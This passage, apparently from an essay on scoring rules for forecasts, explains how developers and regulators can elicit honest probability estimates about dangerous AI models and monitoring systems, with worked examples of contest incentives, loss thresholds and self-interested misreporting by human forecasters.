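A decision maker can get honest forecasts for every action by sometimes choosing at random. In the model of Chen, Kash and colleagues, as Oesterheld and Conitzer describe it, every action must have some chance of being chosen, and the expert's score is divided by the chance of the action taken. If an action with a 1% chance is chosen, the score is multiplied by a hundred, so on average each forecast counts as much as if its action were certain to be taken. The developer could use this method to choose between two monitoring systems that both work tolerably well, but it could not reasonably accept a 1% chance of releasing a dangerous model to get honest forecasts.

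*Joint Scoring Rules* proposes that experts compete. Each is paid for beating the other's forecast for the chosen action, and the decision maker judges every action by the most favourable forecast it receives. Omar no longer gains by getting the developer to choose an easy-to-predict action, because that action is easier for his rival to predict too.

One of the remedies in *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) is to use outcomes that the evaluator can observe before the decision. For AI, this is often the most practical option. For example, Omar could forecast how many attacks each of two monitoring systems will catch in a test. The developer can then run the test on both systems and score both forecasts before it chooses one. The usefulness of the result depends on how realistic the test is.

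Even an honest expert can mislead if the decision maker asks about the wrong outcomes. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (2026) gives the example of a firm deciding whether to update its software:

| Outcome | Keep old software | Install update |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeds target | 5% | 45% |
| Meets target | 65% | 30% |
| Minor failure | 25% | 5% |
| Major failure | 5% | 20% |

The update has a lower chance of failure than the other choice, 25% compared with 30%, but four times the chance of a major failure. If the firm asks only about success and failure, the update looks safer. Since the firm sees the result of only one choice, it can't tell afterwards whether it missed something important about the other.

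### Prizes for the winner

A proper score encourages honesty when forecasters want the best expected score, but in a contest with a single prize, they want to finish first instead.

Suppose ten forecasters all believe that a crossing has a 20% chance, and the user's threshold θ is 0.1. If all of them say 20%, they tie, and each has a one in ten chance of the prize. If one says 0% instead, that forecaster wins outright whenever no crossing follows, which is 80% of the time, under both the Brier score and the decision-based score. The user who then takes the winner's advice will have no protection against a risk twice her threshold.

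The organiser can avoid this by paying all the forecasters according to their scores. If there has to be a single prize, a lottery also works. With ten forecasters, each could have a (1 − her Brier score)/10 chance of winning, and the organiser would keep the prize if nobody won. A forecaster could then improve her chances only by lowering her own expected score.

### Who sets the loss

Suppose a developer has to decide whether to protect 20 models at $1 million each. Nadia gives every model a 30% chance of being dangerous and Marco gives every model 5%. Three turn out to be dangerous. If unprotected, each dangerous model would cost the developer $5 million in lost business and compensation. The total cost to everyone, including the developer's $5 million, would be $10 million per dangerous model.

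| Whose costs | θ | Regret following Nadia | Regret following Marco |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's | 0.2 | $17 million | $12 million |
| Everyone's | 0.1 | $17 million | $27 million |

If the developer sets the loss, Marco ranks first. The developer saves money on safeguards and can cite the ranking as evidence that Nadia is an alarmist. A neutral score wouldn't prevent this, because Marco also has the better Brier score (0.1375 against 0.15), so a developer that wanted Marco to rank first could argue for leaving costs out of the score.

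Letting the developer forecast its own models is riskier still. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) shows that an expert who cares about the decision has a reason to misreport unless the score offsets that interest. Suppose a release would earn the developer $150 million, and a regulator will block it if the developer's forecast of danger exceeds 15%. The regulator also pays the developer $1 million times one minus the Brier score. A developer that believes the chance is 40% but reports 14% loses about $68,000 in expected payment and keeps the $150 million. To make honesty worthwhile, the regulator would have to pay it roughly what the blocked release would have earned.

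Regulators have interests of their own. An agency that the public blames for disasters but not for delays will prefer a low θ, which favours forecasters who give high probabilities. Readers can allow for such interests if they know the θ at which the ranking changes. Here it changes at θ = 0.15, so a reader who thinks a dangerous model would do more than about $6.7 million of damage should prefer Nadia's forecasts.
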